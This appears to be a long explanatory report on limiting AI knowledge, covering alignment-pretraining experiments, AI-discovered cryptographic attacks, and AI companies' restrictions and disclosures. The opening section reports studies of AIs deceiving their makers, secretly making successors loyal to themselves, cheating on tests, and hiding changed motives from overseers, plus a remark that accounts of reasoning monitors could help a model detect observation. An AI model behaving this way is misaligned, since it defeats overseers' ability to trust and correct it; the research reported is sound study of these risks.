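A narrower form of the idea is to withhold text about AI itself. A model could become harder to control if it learned from such text what methods its overseers use or how AI systems are expected to behave. For example, a model trained on many stories in which AIs deceive their makers might do the same when told that it is an AI, a problem researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

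Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four small language models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used lists of terms to find documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds, such as the fictional computer HAL 9000. They replaced these documents, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, with others. The last two models learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's artificial documents and badly in the other's.

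The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned option and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the AI's developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The artificial documents covered the situations in one group of questions but not the other, so that the researchers could test whether the effects spread.

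| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing text about AI. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the ordinary model only slightly preferred the aligned option. Its score is weak evidence that web text had made it actively misaligned. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models could be chance. The effect of the good examples is probably too large to be chance, and it extended to questions for which nobody had written documents.

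Some of the effect survived later training. After fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the good examples lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. However, the model trained with bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning, which the simple theory of self-fulfilling misalignment would not predict.

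Larger models have given less encouraging results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, one copy was trained on 230,000 of the good documents and another on as many of the bad ones. The third skipped this stage. All three went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but by smaller margins. In realistic conversations, good and bad documents mostly led to similar behaviour. In tests where the models acted on their own, such as programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers note that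 340 million tokens may have been too few. They did not test removing text about AI, so the result is evidence against adding good examples but only weak evidence about filtering.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues studied how easily later training overrides such lessons, using models with up to 110 billion weights. In their invented world, an AI picks ships for trading voyages. They used midtraining documents to teach some models to follow a charter of rules and others to pick the cheapest ship. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the policies conflicted. One charter-trained model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheapest ship, the figure fell to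 13 per cent.

In conversation, that model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. An overseer who relied on what it said would have missed the change. The experiment is artificial and concerns a motive the researchers added, so it does not show that a few examples could give a model knowledge it had never had.

None of these experiments measured whether a model that knows less about people or AI is worse at deception. Tice and colleagues measured which option their models preferred, and the models were too weak to carry out an elaborate deception. Their best result also fits poorly with the argument for keeping models ignorant, since many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful plan before rejecting it. A model trained on them may choose better while learning more about how deception works. The researchers still think it could be useful to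 filter out some technical material, such as detailed accounts of how overseers monitor a model's written reasoning, which might help a model work out when someone is watching.

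## How can a mathematical discovery be dangerous?

Most theorems cannot hurt anyone, but cryptography is the exception. Proposals for an AI that studies only mathematics do not account for it. Mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly protect bank transfers, private messages and software updates, and a quick solution would break that protection. Using such a solution may take only a computer and a program, without the materials or laboratory skill needed for a biological weapon. Finding one does not require understanding people, so an AI confined to abstract problems, such as Hubinger's STEM AI, could find one while doing exactly what its developers built it to do.

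### Calculations that are hard to reverse

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature is a number that only the signer of a message could have produced and that anyone can check. Public-key cryptography lets strangers encrypt and sign messages without first sharing a secret. It depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse.

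Multiplication is the best-known example. Multiplying 1,009 by 7,919 takes a minute on paper and gives 7,990,271. Finding the two factors of 7,990,271 takes much longer, as Hindustan Times illustrates with these same numbers. Someone who tries each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) succeeds at the 169th attempt. RSA, a system that dates from the 1970s, builds a lock from this difference. With these small numbers it works as follows:

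1. The owner picks the primes 1,009 and 7,919, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, 7,990,271, along with a small number, here 5.
2. A sender whose message is 42 raises it to the fifth power, divides by 7,990,271 and sends the remainder, 2,846,896.
3. The owner subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, 1,008 and 7,918, to get 7,981,344. The owner then finds a secret number that, multiplied by 5, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 7,981,344. That number is 1,596,269.
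4. The owner raises 2,846,896 to the power 1,596,269, divides by 7,990,271 again, and the remainder is 42.

The owner signs a message by raising it to the secret power. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the fifth power and comparing the result with the message. An attacker who factors 7,990,271 can repeat the third step, then read everything sent to the owner and sign anything in the owner's name.

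Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and no published method lets an existing computer factor them in a reasonable time. But nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. RSA therefore relies on a hardness assumption, which is an unproven belief that nobody can solve a certain problem quickly. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, notes that people have found only a handful of problems suitable for cryptography. He thinks too few researchers have studied even the older ones for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

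Another of these problems, the discrete logarithm, uses powers instead of products. When you divide successive powers of 3 by 17, the remainders begin 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16, in no obvious order. Computing the remainder for a given power is easy, but finding which power leaves a remainder of 12 (the thirteenth) takes a search. With a divisor hundreds of digits long, that search is impractical, as far as anyone knows. Elliptic-curve cryptography applies the same idea to points on a curve, which allows much shorter keys. Much of the web relies on one curve, P-256.

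A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum effects to speed up certain calculations, would solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) puts the largest number that a quantum computer has factored "without cheating" at 15. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once such a machine exists, so replacement encryption methods are needed well before then.

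The leading replacements rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One lattice problem looks like school algebra. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 4 and y = 7, and the owner publishes the equations 3x + 5y = 47 and 2x + 9y = 71. Anyone can solve them. If the owner instead adds a small error to each total and publishes 48 and 70, the usual method gives x ≈ 4.8 and y ≈ 6.7, which round to 5 and 7, so x is wrong. With two unknowns an attacker can try the nearby values, but with hundreds of unknowns the errors make the result useless. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, or LWE. It is a lattice problem because the possible totals without errors form a grid, and finding the secret means finding the grid point closest to the published totals.

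A table of random coefficients for hundreds of unknowns takes up a lot of space. The two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, save space by using structured lattices, in which a fixed rule generates other rows of coefficients from one row. For example, the rule might turn 3, 5, 2, 9 into −9, 3, 5, 2. But an attacker may be able to exploit this pattern. Unstructured lattices lack the pattern but are less efficient.

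Symmetric ciphers need no such problem, because both sides already share a key and the designer does not have to build in a secret shortcut for one of them. The most widely used symmetric cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), jumbles the data repeatedly in a deliberately messy way. Green thinks extra intelligence will make slower progress against that mess than against the neat structures of public-key cryptography.

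### Why one algorithm can affect so many systems

Unlike a programming error in one company's product, which endangers that product's users, a fast way to factor large numbers would endanger everyone who relies on RSA. Even carefully written software would be vulnerable, because RSA's security depends on large numbers being hard to factor.

Web certificates show how far the damage could spread. A certificate authority signs a site's certificate, which lets a browser check that the site is what it claims to be. According to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026), a monitoring site counted 629.3 million new certificates in November 2026, and just 64 issuers that use P-256 keys had signed 173.2 million of them. An attacker who recovered an authority's key could forge certificates and impersonate legitimate sites, including sites whose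 own keys were sound.

Replacing a cryptographic system is slow. Researchers must first agree on a new one, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has spent nearly a decade choosing post-quantum methods. Then software makers must add the new system, and the people who run servers and devices must install it. One reason this takes years, as reported in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, is that many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, so an organisation has to update each separately. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to convert the rest.

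The new methods also use more data. A key exchange takes 64 bytes with elliptic curves and 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM, according to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025). Adoption has been uneven. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, told Tom's Hardware that 73 per cent of browser connections to it already use post-quantum encryption (*Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*). Only 18 per cent of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites, support it.

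A few powerful companies can sometimes move faster. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, posted in December 2026, gives certificate authorities a little over three months, until 15 March 2027, to stop using P-256 keys. After that, Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. But the deadline covers only the authorities' keys, and authorities can meet it by switching to another conventional system, so the longer move to post-quantum signatures is still to come.

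These delays set cryptanalysis apart from most hacking. A software maker can often repair an ordinary flaw within days of its discovery. But if someone publishes a fast attack on a mathematical problem that widely used encryption relies on, attackers can start using it at once, while defenders may need years to respond. Even then, no repair can protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

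### What "breaking" encryption can mean

News reports tend to use "cracked" for several different events, which call for very different responses.

| Event | What has changed | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical advance | A problem is easier than people believed in some setting, but attacking any real system costs as much as before | More research, and perhaps a different choice for future systems |
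| Weaker margin | An attack on a real system costs less than before, but still more than anyone can afford | Larger keys or a planned replacement |
| Practical break | An attacker with a realistic budget can recover keys or forge signatures | Urgent replacement |
| Implementation bug | A program carries out sound mathematics wrongly | A software update |

In practice, implementation bugs cause most problems with cryptography. A specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says that attackers very rarely attack even bad cryptography, because attacking the implementation is easier. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found implementation bugs in several major cryptographic libraries before it found anything wrong with the mathematics.

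Designers choose keys well beyond any attacker's ability to break, so that a system stays secure even if attacks improve somewhat. Better quantum algorithms have been reducing this margin for elliptic curves, for example. Cloudflare reports an estimate by Oratomic, a quantum-computing company, that a machine with only 10,000 qubits (quantum bits) could break the elliptic curve P-256. No machine can do this yet, but engineers have less progress to make before one can.

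A practical attack on an encryption scheme can appear suddenly. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, had withstood several years of scrutiny when two researchers showed in 2022 that a laptop could break it in about an hour. Few people had adopted SIKE, so little needed replacing.

Weakening an assumption also does not automatically break the encryption that relies on it. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, considers the most extreme case, a proof that P = NP. Such a proof would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also, in a technical sense, easy to solve. Even then, she says, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently anyone could solve these problems in practice.

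### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that Mythos Preview found. The more serious one was on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a NIST competition.

HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of the lattice isomorphism problem. The attacker has descriptions of two lattices that have the same shape but point in different directions, and has to find the rotation that makes them match. Researchers had already attacked related problems. In *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden describe an attack from 2024 that worked only for number systems that cryptographers do not use. Others had proved that an attacker could do better against HAWK by finding an extra symmetry in its lattice. A symmetry is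 a way of moving the lattice that puts it back exactly on itself, as a quarter-turn does for a square grid. Nobody knew whether a usable extra symmetry existed until Mythos found one.

The one Anthropic researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another then made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use.

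For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the same number of steps per second, the old attack would need about 28,000 years on that server.

This was a practical break of HAWK-256, a version that HAWK's designers had offered as a challenge for attackers and never proposed for real use. The attack reduced the security margin of the larger versions but remains impractical against them. It still takes exponential time, meaning that the computation required multiplies with each fixed increase in key size. Anthropic says the attack halves the effective key size, so doubling HAWK's keys would restore the intended security. But HAWK's main attraction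 was its efficiency, and with keys twice as long it had little advantage over its rivals. Its designers withdrew it from the competition soon after Anthropic published the attack.

The evidence is unusually good for a company's claim about its own model. Anthropic released the program, so anyone can test whether it recovers keys. The company had also shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and their withdrawal suggests they found it convincing.

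Green finds it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos combined known tools more thoroughly than people had. A developer trying to prevent such a discovery by removing dangerous documents would have struggled to identify them, because the tools came from ordinary published research on lattices.

The same case is also a good argument for letting models do cryptanalysis. NIST runs public competitions so that researchers can find weaknesses in a scheme before anyone depends on it. If HAWK had been adopted and Mythos had found this symmetry ten years later, the world would have faced another slow replacement. Defenders might not have known that HAWK needed replacing if a criminal group had found the symmetry first.

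### The attack on reduced AES

AES-128, the version with the shortest key, puts each block of data through ten rounds of the same scrambling operation. Nobody knows a practical attack on all ten, so researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos improved an attack on seven rounds.

The attack assumes that the attacker can choose texts, have them encrypted under an unknown key and see the results. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by storing a huge table of partial results and looking up matches in it. Earlier attacks of this type had to repeat one stage for each of 256 possible values. Mythos removed the need for this repetition by devising the Möbius Bridge, a way of labelling the table entries that gives the same label whichever value is correct. Computing the labels took extra work, which Mythos offset with other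 savings. The final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one measures running time.

The speed-up is only a theoretical advance, in the terms used above, and users of AES have nothing to change. The attack requires about 2^105 chosen texts. At a trillion encryptions a second, producing them would take more than a trillion years. Green puts the remaining work at 2^89 operations and doubts that the speed-up is real, since nobody can run the attack to check.

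Another Anthropic researcher built software that let Mythos propose ideas, test them and criticise its own results. The first runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied for anything easy to be left to find. The researcher replied that models give up too easily and need a lot of prompting, and later told Mythos to try seven rounds. Over the next three days, Mythos received only three substantive messages, all in effect telling it to keep looking for something hard and worth publishing. It then found the central idea and refined the attack over a few more days. The work again cost about $100,000.

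Checking the attack took much longer than discovering it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They and their colleagues spent several hundred hours learning the subject, checking the claim and preparing the paper. With HAWK, a successful run of the program had mostly settled whether the attack worked. Green considers the gap between discovery and checking the main obstacle to faster progress, because models produce convincing false results more readily than true ones, and people have to sort them. This obstacle is smallest for the most dangerous discoveries, however, because an attacker with a practical break can test it on a real key.

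In its July announcement, Anthropic also reports a preliminary attack that falls between the two. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of them needed 2^86 steps, while Mythos found one that recovers a key within hours on a desktop computer. The new attack does not work on all 24 rounds, but researchers can run it, so they are much more confident in it than in the AES result.

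### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography containing results from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of LWE related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, meaning it is faster on large enough problems, but it is much slower at the key sizes people use.

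Both statements can be true because the number of steps an algorithm takes at one problem size is a poor guide to how fast that number grows. As a toy example, with formulas that are not from the papers, suppose an old method takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 2^((log2 n)^3) steps. The old method's step count is exponential, while the new one's is quasi-polynomial, meaning it eventually outgrows any fixed power of n but rises far more slowly than an exponential.

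| Size n | Old toy method | New toy method |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^128 | 2^729 |
| 4,096 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,728 |
| 8,192 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,197 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,744 |
| 65,536 | 2^16,384 | 2^4,096 |

The old and new methods take equal work near n = 9,100. A system with n = 512 is no less secure than before, because an attacker would still use the old method. Above n = 9,100, increasing the key size now adds less security. Doubling n from 16,384 to 32,768 would once have raised the work of an attack from 2^4,096 to 2^8,192, but with the new method the work rises only from 2^2,744 to 2^3,375.

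The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment on the same day. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* summarises its view in similar terms: if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, security against quantum attack would grow more slowly than people had believed. At today's sizes, the group considers the attack far more expensive than existing ones, which are themselves out of reach. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports its estimate that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Written out, that number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives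 the same figure as a number of qubits, which would be just as unattainable.)

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the group also expects researchers to improve the attack soon. In the toy formulas, replacing the cube in the new method with a square would make the two methods take the same number of steps at n = 256 instead of 9,100, and at n = 512 an attack would take 2^81 steps instead of 2^128. Nothing indicates that such an improvement is possible for the real algorithm, which would need to improve much more to become a threat. But a very large gap at today's sizes does not rule out a later threat, because a small change in a formula like this can greatly reduce the size at which the new method becomes faster.

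Anthropic says that its long-term confidence in structured lattices has fallen, though it still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods available. It also says that the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured lattices, as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports. The review group agrees that those results support unstructured lattices. In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, the group advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods. The older systems would fall to far smaller quantum computers, so waiting would leave people less safe. The group also recommends hybrids, which combine methods that rest on different assumptions so that an attacker has to defeat both.

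Some parts of this assessment have stronger support than others. Anthropic released versions of the main claims in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Such checking is valuable in this field, where a claimed quantum attack on lattices alarmed cryptographers in 2024 until reviewers found an error. Experts must still judge whether the theorem has the implications for a real system that people think it has, because the program can't check that. Anthropic's reassurance that it found no better attack for ordinary computers is harder to assess, because its value depends on how thorough the search was. The review group has asked AI companies to disclose what they tried and how much effort they spent.

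Outsiders know even less about some other discoveries. On 2 December the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had told it of findings that affect cryptography now in use, but it did not name the systems. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that nobody shared the findings with it. According to Infobae, Mozilla understands that they include a substantial advance in attacking at least one system with ordinary computers, so an attacker might not have to wait for a quantum computer. Some suspect that the affected system is P-256, partly because browser makers began to abandon it within days. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant, told CNA that nothing in those moves indicates that the browser makers believe a practical break of P-256 exists today (*Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*). A smaller security margin would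 be enough to explain the moves, but other cryptographers cannot check this while the details remain secret.

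## What have AI companies restricted in mathematics?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to limit work on the mathematics behind encryption, including work by their own staff. News of an internal OpenAI message came out on 30 November, US agencies issued two warnings on 2 December, and the companies described some of their restrictions in a joint statement on 5 December. The known restrictions cover what staff may ask the models, what help the models may give, and which results the companies will publish. Neither the joint statement nor the accounts of the OpenAI message mention removing cryptography from training data.

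### The message at OpenAI

The technology news site The Information reviewed a message to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. According to The Free Press Journal's account of The Information's report, Chen told researchers to "tread carefully" with cryptography because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He told them not to ask OpenAI's models cryptography questions or use the models for open-ended research of their own. The restricted areas included lattice problems, on which the main post-quantum standards rely.

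OpenAI continued some of its cryptography research, according to Stephanie Palazzolo, who reported the story. Other accounts say the company moved its work on breaking encryption to a strict "need to know" basis. The rule therefore seems to limit who may pose these problems, allowing an authorised group to continue but not researchers elsewhere in the company.

Some news agencies described a much broader rule. Nieuws.nl's *OpenAI waarschuwt voor AI bij wiskundige vraagstukken*, a Dutch version of their account, reports that OpenAI asked its researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical and algorithmic problems in general. But the warning from Chen that follows is about algorithmic problems in encryption, which fits the narrower version. A ban on all mathematics would also be surprising, because AI companies rely heavily on mathematical problems to train and test their models.

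OpenAI had neither confirmed the report nor released the message when The Free Press Journal's article appeared, and the joint statement does not mention the message. The Information's account is therefore the only source for the scope of the rule. But the joint statement makes that account easier to believe, because it reveals that OpenAI had recently found weaknesses in encryption that people use today. Chen may have been reacting to those weaknesses or to the prospect of finding more.

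Chen thought a cryptographic break could do even more damage than PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of the web. Researchers at the security firm Calif found the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and another firm, Wiz, found them separately. PHP's maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October, and some organisations took their sites offline as attempted attacks surged. Chen's view is plausible, because replacing encryption takes far longer than patching PHP did.

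The PHP case also shows a weakness in his approach. Two firms found the same flaws, so one company's silence would not have kept them hidden. OpenAI has released models that anyone can download, and a rule for its own staff does not affect what outsiders ask those models or whether they publish the answers.

### Two warnings on one day

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that this, together with quantum computing, "presents a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

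The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) quotes it. The three agencies repeated that American companies had disclosed such discoveries, but after consulting the companies they judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They also called on industry and government to upgrade the country's systems "expeditiously", and tied the effort to an executive order on cryptography that the president had signed in June.

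The two statements differ in tone partly because the NSA wrote its own for national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that these systems handle intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. Some of that information must stay secret for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

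The difficulty of changing equipment is another reason for the NSA's urgency. A device typically checks a digital signature before accepting an update to its firmware, the built-in software that makes it run. The checking method may be hard to change once the device is in use. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that a bad purchase could therefore create a lasting vulnerability and force the owner to replace the hardware. A rule requiring quantum-resistant methods in new national security purchases was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. The NSA would therefore have had reason to press its suppliers that month even without any discovery by an AI company.

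The statements are also logically compatible. The three agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so there could still be a present danger to a few valuable targets or a later danger to everyone. Nothing public indicates which of these they had in mind, if either. Joseph Hall of the company Quantum Secure Encryption took the warning as a comment on the pace of mathematical discovery, not as a claim that encryption had failed, but Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, still called such a statement from the NSA "not business as usual". Both spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

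A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's lattice papers, but would not name the companies involved. Many readers had assumed that the NSA was responding to those papers, which Anthropic had published two days earlier. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, suggested that either a company had found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers or compute discrete logarithms, or the NSA was worried about the lattice result after all. The companies' later statement ruled out the lattice result, which makes Carter's other explanation more likely but does not confirm it.

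Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple, publicly supported the NSA's advice. According to The Insider's *OpenAI и Anthropic обнаружили уязвимости в основе систем защиты интернета*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that technology companies had received information they could not yet share. He also urged people not to underestimate the threat and proposed calling the new methods "post-AI" instead of "post-quantum". His remarks are some evidence that people outside the AI companies took the findings seriously, although Cloudflare sells security services.

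### What the companies confirmed

The companies gave their fullest account in the joint statement published on OpenAI's website. According to the statement, each company found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some current encryption while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the US government. The companies said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards and are not "an immediate threat to the public". They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

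Both companies were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures differ in what they act on, and the evidence for them varies.

| Measure | What it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff may not put cryptography questions to models | Problems set | Press account of an internal message |
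| Models will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography | Answers given | Joint statement, in general terms |
| Only some people may see the findings | Access to results | Joint statement |
| Methods and exact dates stay secret | Publication | Joint statement |
| Removing cryptography from training data | What the model learns | None in the statement or the accounts of Chen's message |

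The lack of any limit on training data is unsurprising. Removing papers on codebreaking would probably not have prevented the attack on HAWK, for example. The companies also say they want to keep testing their models' abilities in cryptography, and a model that had never learned the subject would be little use for that. An intermediate option would be to leave textbooks in the training data but exclude codebreaking problems from reinforcement learning. Neither company has mentioned this option in its account of the restrictions.

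Since the models keep their abilities, the restrictions depend on people and on software around the models. Anyone who stole the weights could escape these restrictions, which explains why the companies tightened security at the same time. But a Financial Times report, relayed by Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), put both companies at or slightly below the third of five levels on a security scale devised by the research organisation RAND. At the third level, a company can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state.

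The findings may be even easier to steal than the models, because a model's weights take up a lot of storage, whereas a few pages may be enough to explain a mathematical method to an expert. Philip Reiner, who heads the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, praised the companies' disclosure but said in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that the companies need to secure their models "like the national security assets they've become".

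The scope of the new safeguards is also unclear. Taken literally, "widely used cryptography" would not include HAWK or a version of a cipher with fewer rounds, but an attack on a weakened cipher can be a step towards an attack on the full one. Permitting work on such systems might therefore help an attacker, but blocking it would also block ordinary academic cryptanalysis. The companies have not explained how the safeguards treat such work, or whether vetted cryptographers will be able to bypass them.

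### Whether to look for attacks

The argument for restraint is that a model may find an attack faster than the world can replace the vulnerable system. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner. American and British authorities have set a goal of the start of 2031, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If a model produces a practical attack before most organisations have moved, someone may steal or leak it while it still works. On this view, a company should avoid creating such knowledge until defenders are ready, or at least let only a few trusted people create it.

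The case against restraint, which OpenAI and Anthropic themselves make in the joint statement, is that a weakness exists whether or not a company looks for it. They point out that cryptographers come to trust a system by trying repeatedly to break it and failing, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also cite an essay published that week by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, which they say argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

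Much depends on how soon adversaries would make them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old encryption system has a flaw. Defenders will finish replacing the system in eight years on their present schedule, or in four if a company finds the flaw now and warns them. An adversary who finds the flaw will keep it secret. The table shows how many years the adversary can exploit the flaw before defenders finish replacing the system.

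| What the company does | Adversary would find the flaw in year 3 | Adversary would find the flaw in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not search | 5 years | 0 years |
| Searches, and the secret holds | 1 year | 0 years |
| Searches, and the adversary steals the finding in year 1 | 3 years | 3 years |

If the adversary is close to finding the flaw, the company should search even if it expects the finding to be stolen, because three years of exposure is better than five. If the adversary is far behind, searching brings no benefit and creates something to steal. (The table leaves out messages that the adversary recorded earlier. Counting them would favour searching, since a faster replacement leaves fewer vulnerable messages to record.)

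Goldwasser's argument, as the companies relay it, assumes that adversaries are close behind. The companies' experience partly supports this, since two competitors separately found weaknesses within a few months. But they have not disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses, and both used unreleased models that most adversaries presumably cannot match. The joint statement adds that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is true but does not show how far behind the others are.

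The answer also depends on which system the company studies. Restraint makes good sense for RSA and elliptic-curve methods. The government already wants organisations to replace them as soon as they can, so another attack on either would barely change that advice and would give thieves another target. Nearly the opposite is true of lattice methods, because organisations are adopting them now and designers can still choose something else. It is therefore strange that Chen's reported rule covers lattices, unless the authorised group at OpenAI is studying them thoroughly.

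Failed attacks on a cipher, however thorough, add little to public trust if they remain secret, which is why the Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to disclose what they tried. The joint statement's assurance that the new findings do not affect the post-quantum standards is weaker than a report that the companies attacked those standards hard and failed. A company could probably publish such a report without helping attackers much.

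### The dispute over disclosure

The lattice papers became public in a confused way. On 15 November, the night before about 20 cryptographers met for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an Anthropic employee who had declined an invitation posted a 283-page draft in the group's Slack channel. The employee casually asked members to share it only with close collaborators. In CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, attendees said they dropped everything to analyse the draft overnight. The review group grew out of that workshop.

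Rumours spread over the next two weeks while Anthropic prepared to publish. According to thezvi's timeline, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain that AI companies were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". Others took this to mean that a company had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which are widely used on the internet. An Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's new website, which contained only a promise of a statement. Elon Musk, who has an audience of nearly 240 million, replied to a post about the RSA rumour, "I've heard this from a few people".

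One leak shows how hard it is to keep part of a secret. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and nobody can practically compute the text from it, but anyone can guess a title, hash it and check for a match. Cryptographers normally prevent this by adding random characters, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. Hoskinson had not added any, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title.

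Anthropic published the papers that evening, and the review group confirmed that they posed no practical threat. Many security specialists were angry. Kostas Chalkias, co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, complained that people had lost sleep, paid consultants and made contingency plans for nothing. James Lyne, chief executive of the security training and research firm SANS Institute, wished that the AI companies had denied the wilder claims sooner. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a member of the review group, called Anthropic "kind of lackadaisical" about its publication date, which kept moving. He also conceded that the group had been unwise to launch its website before the papers came out.

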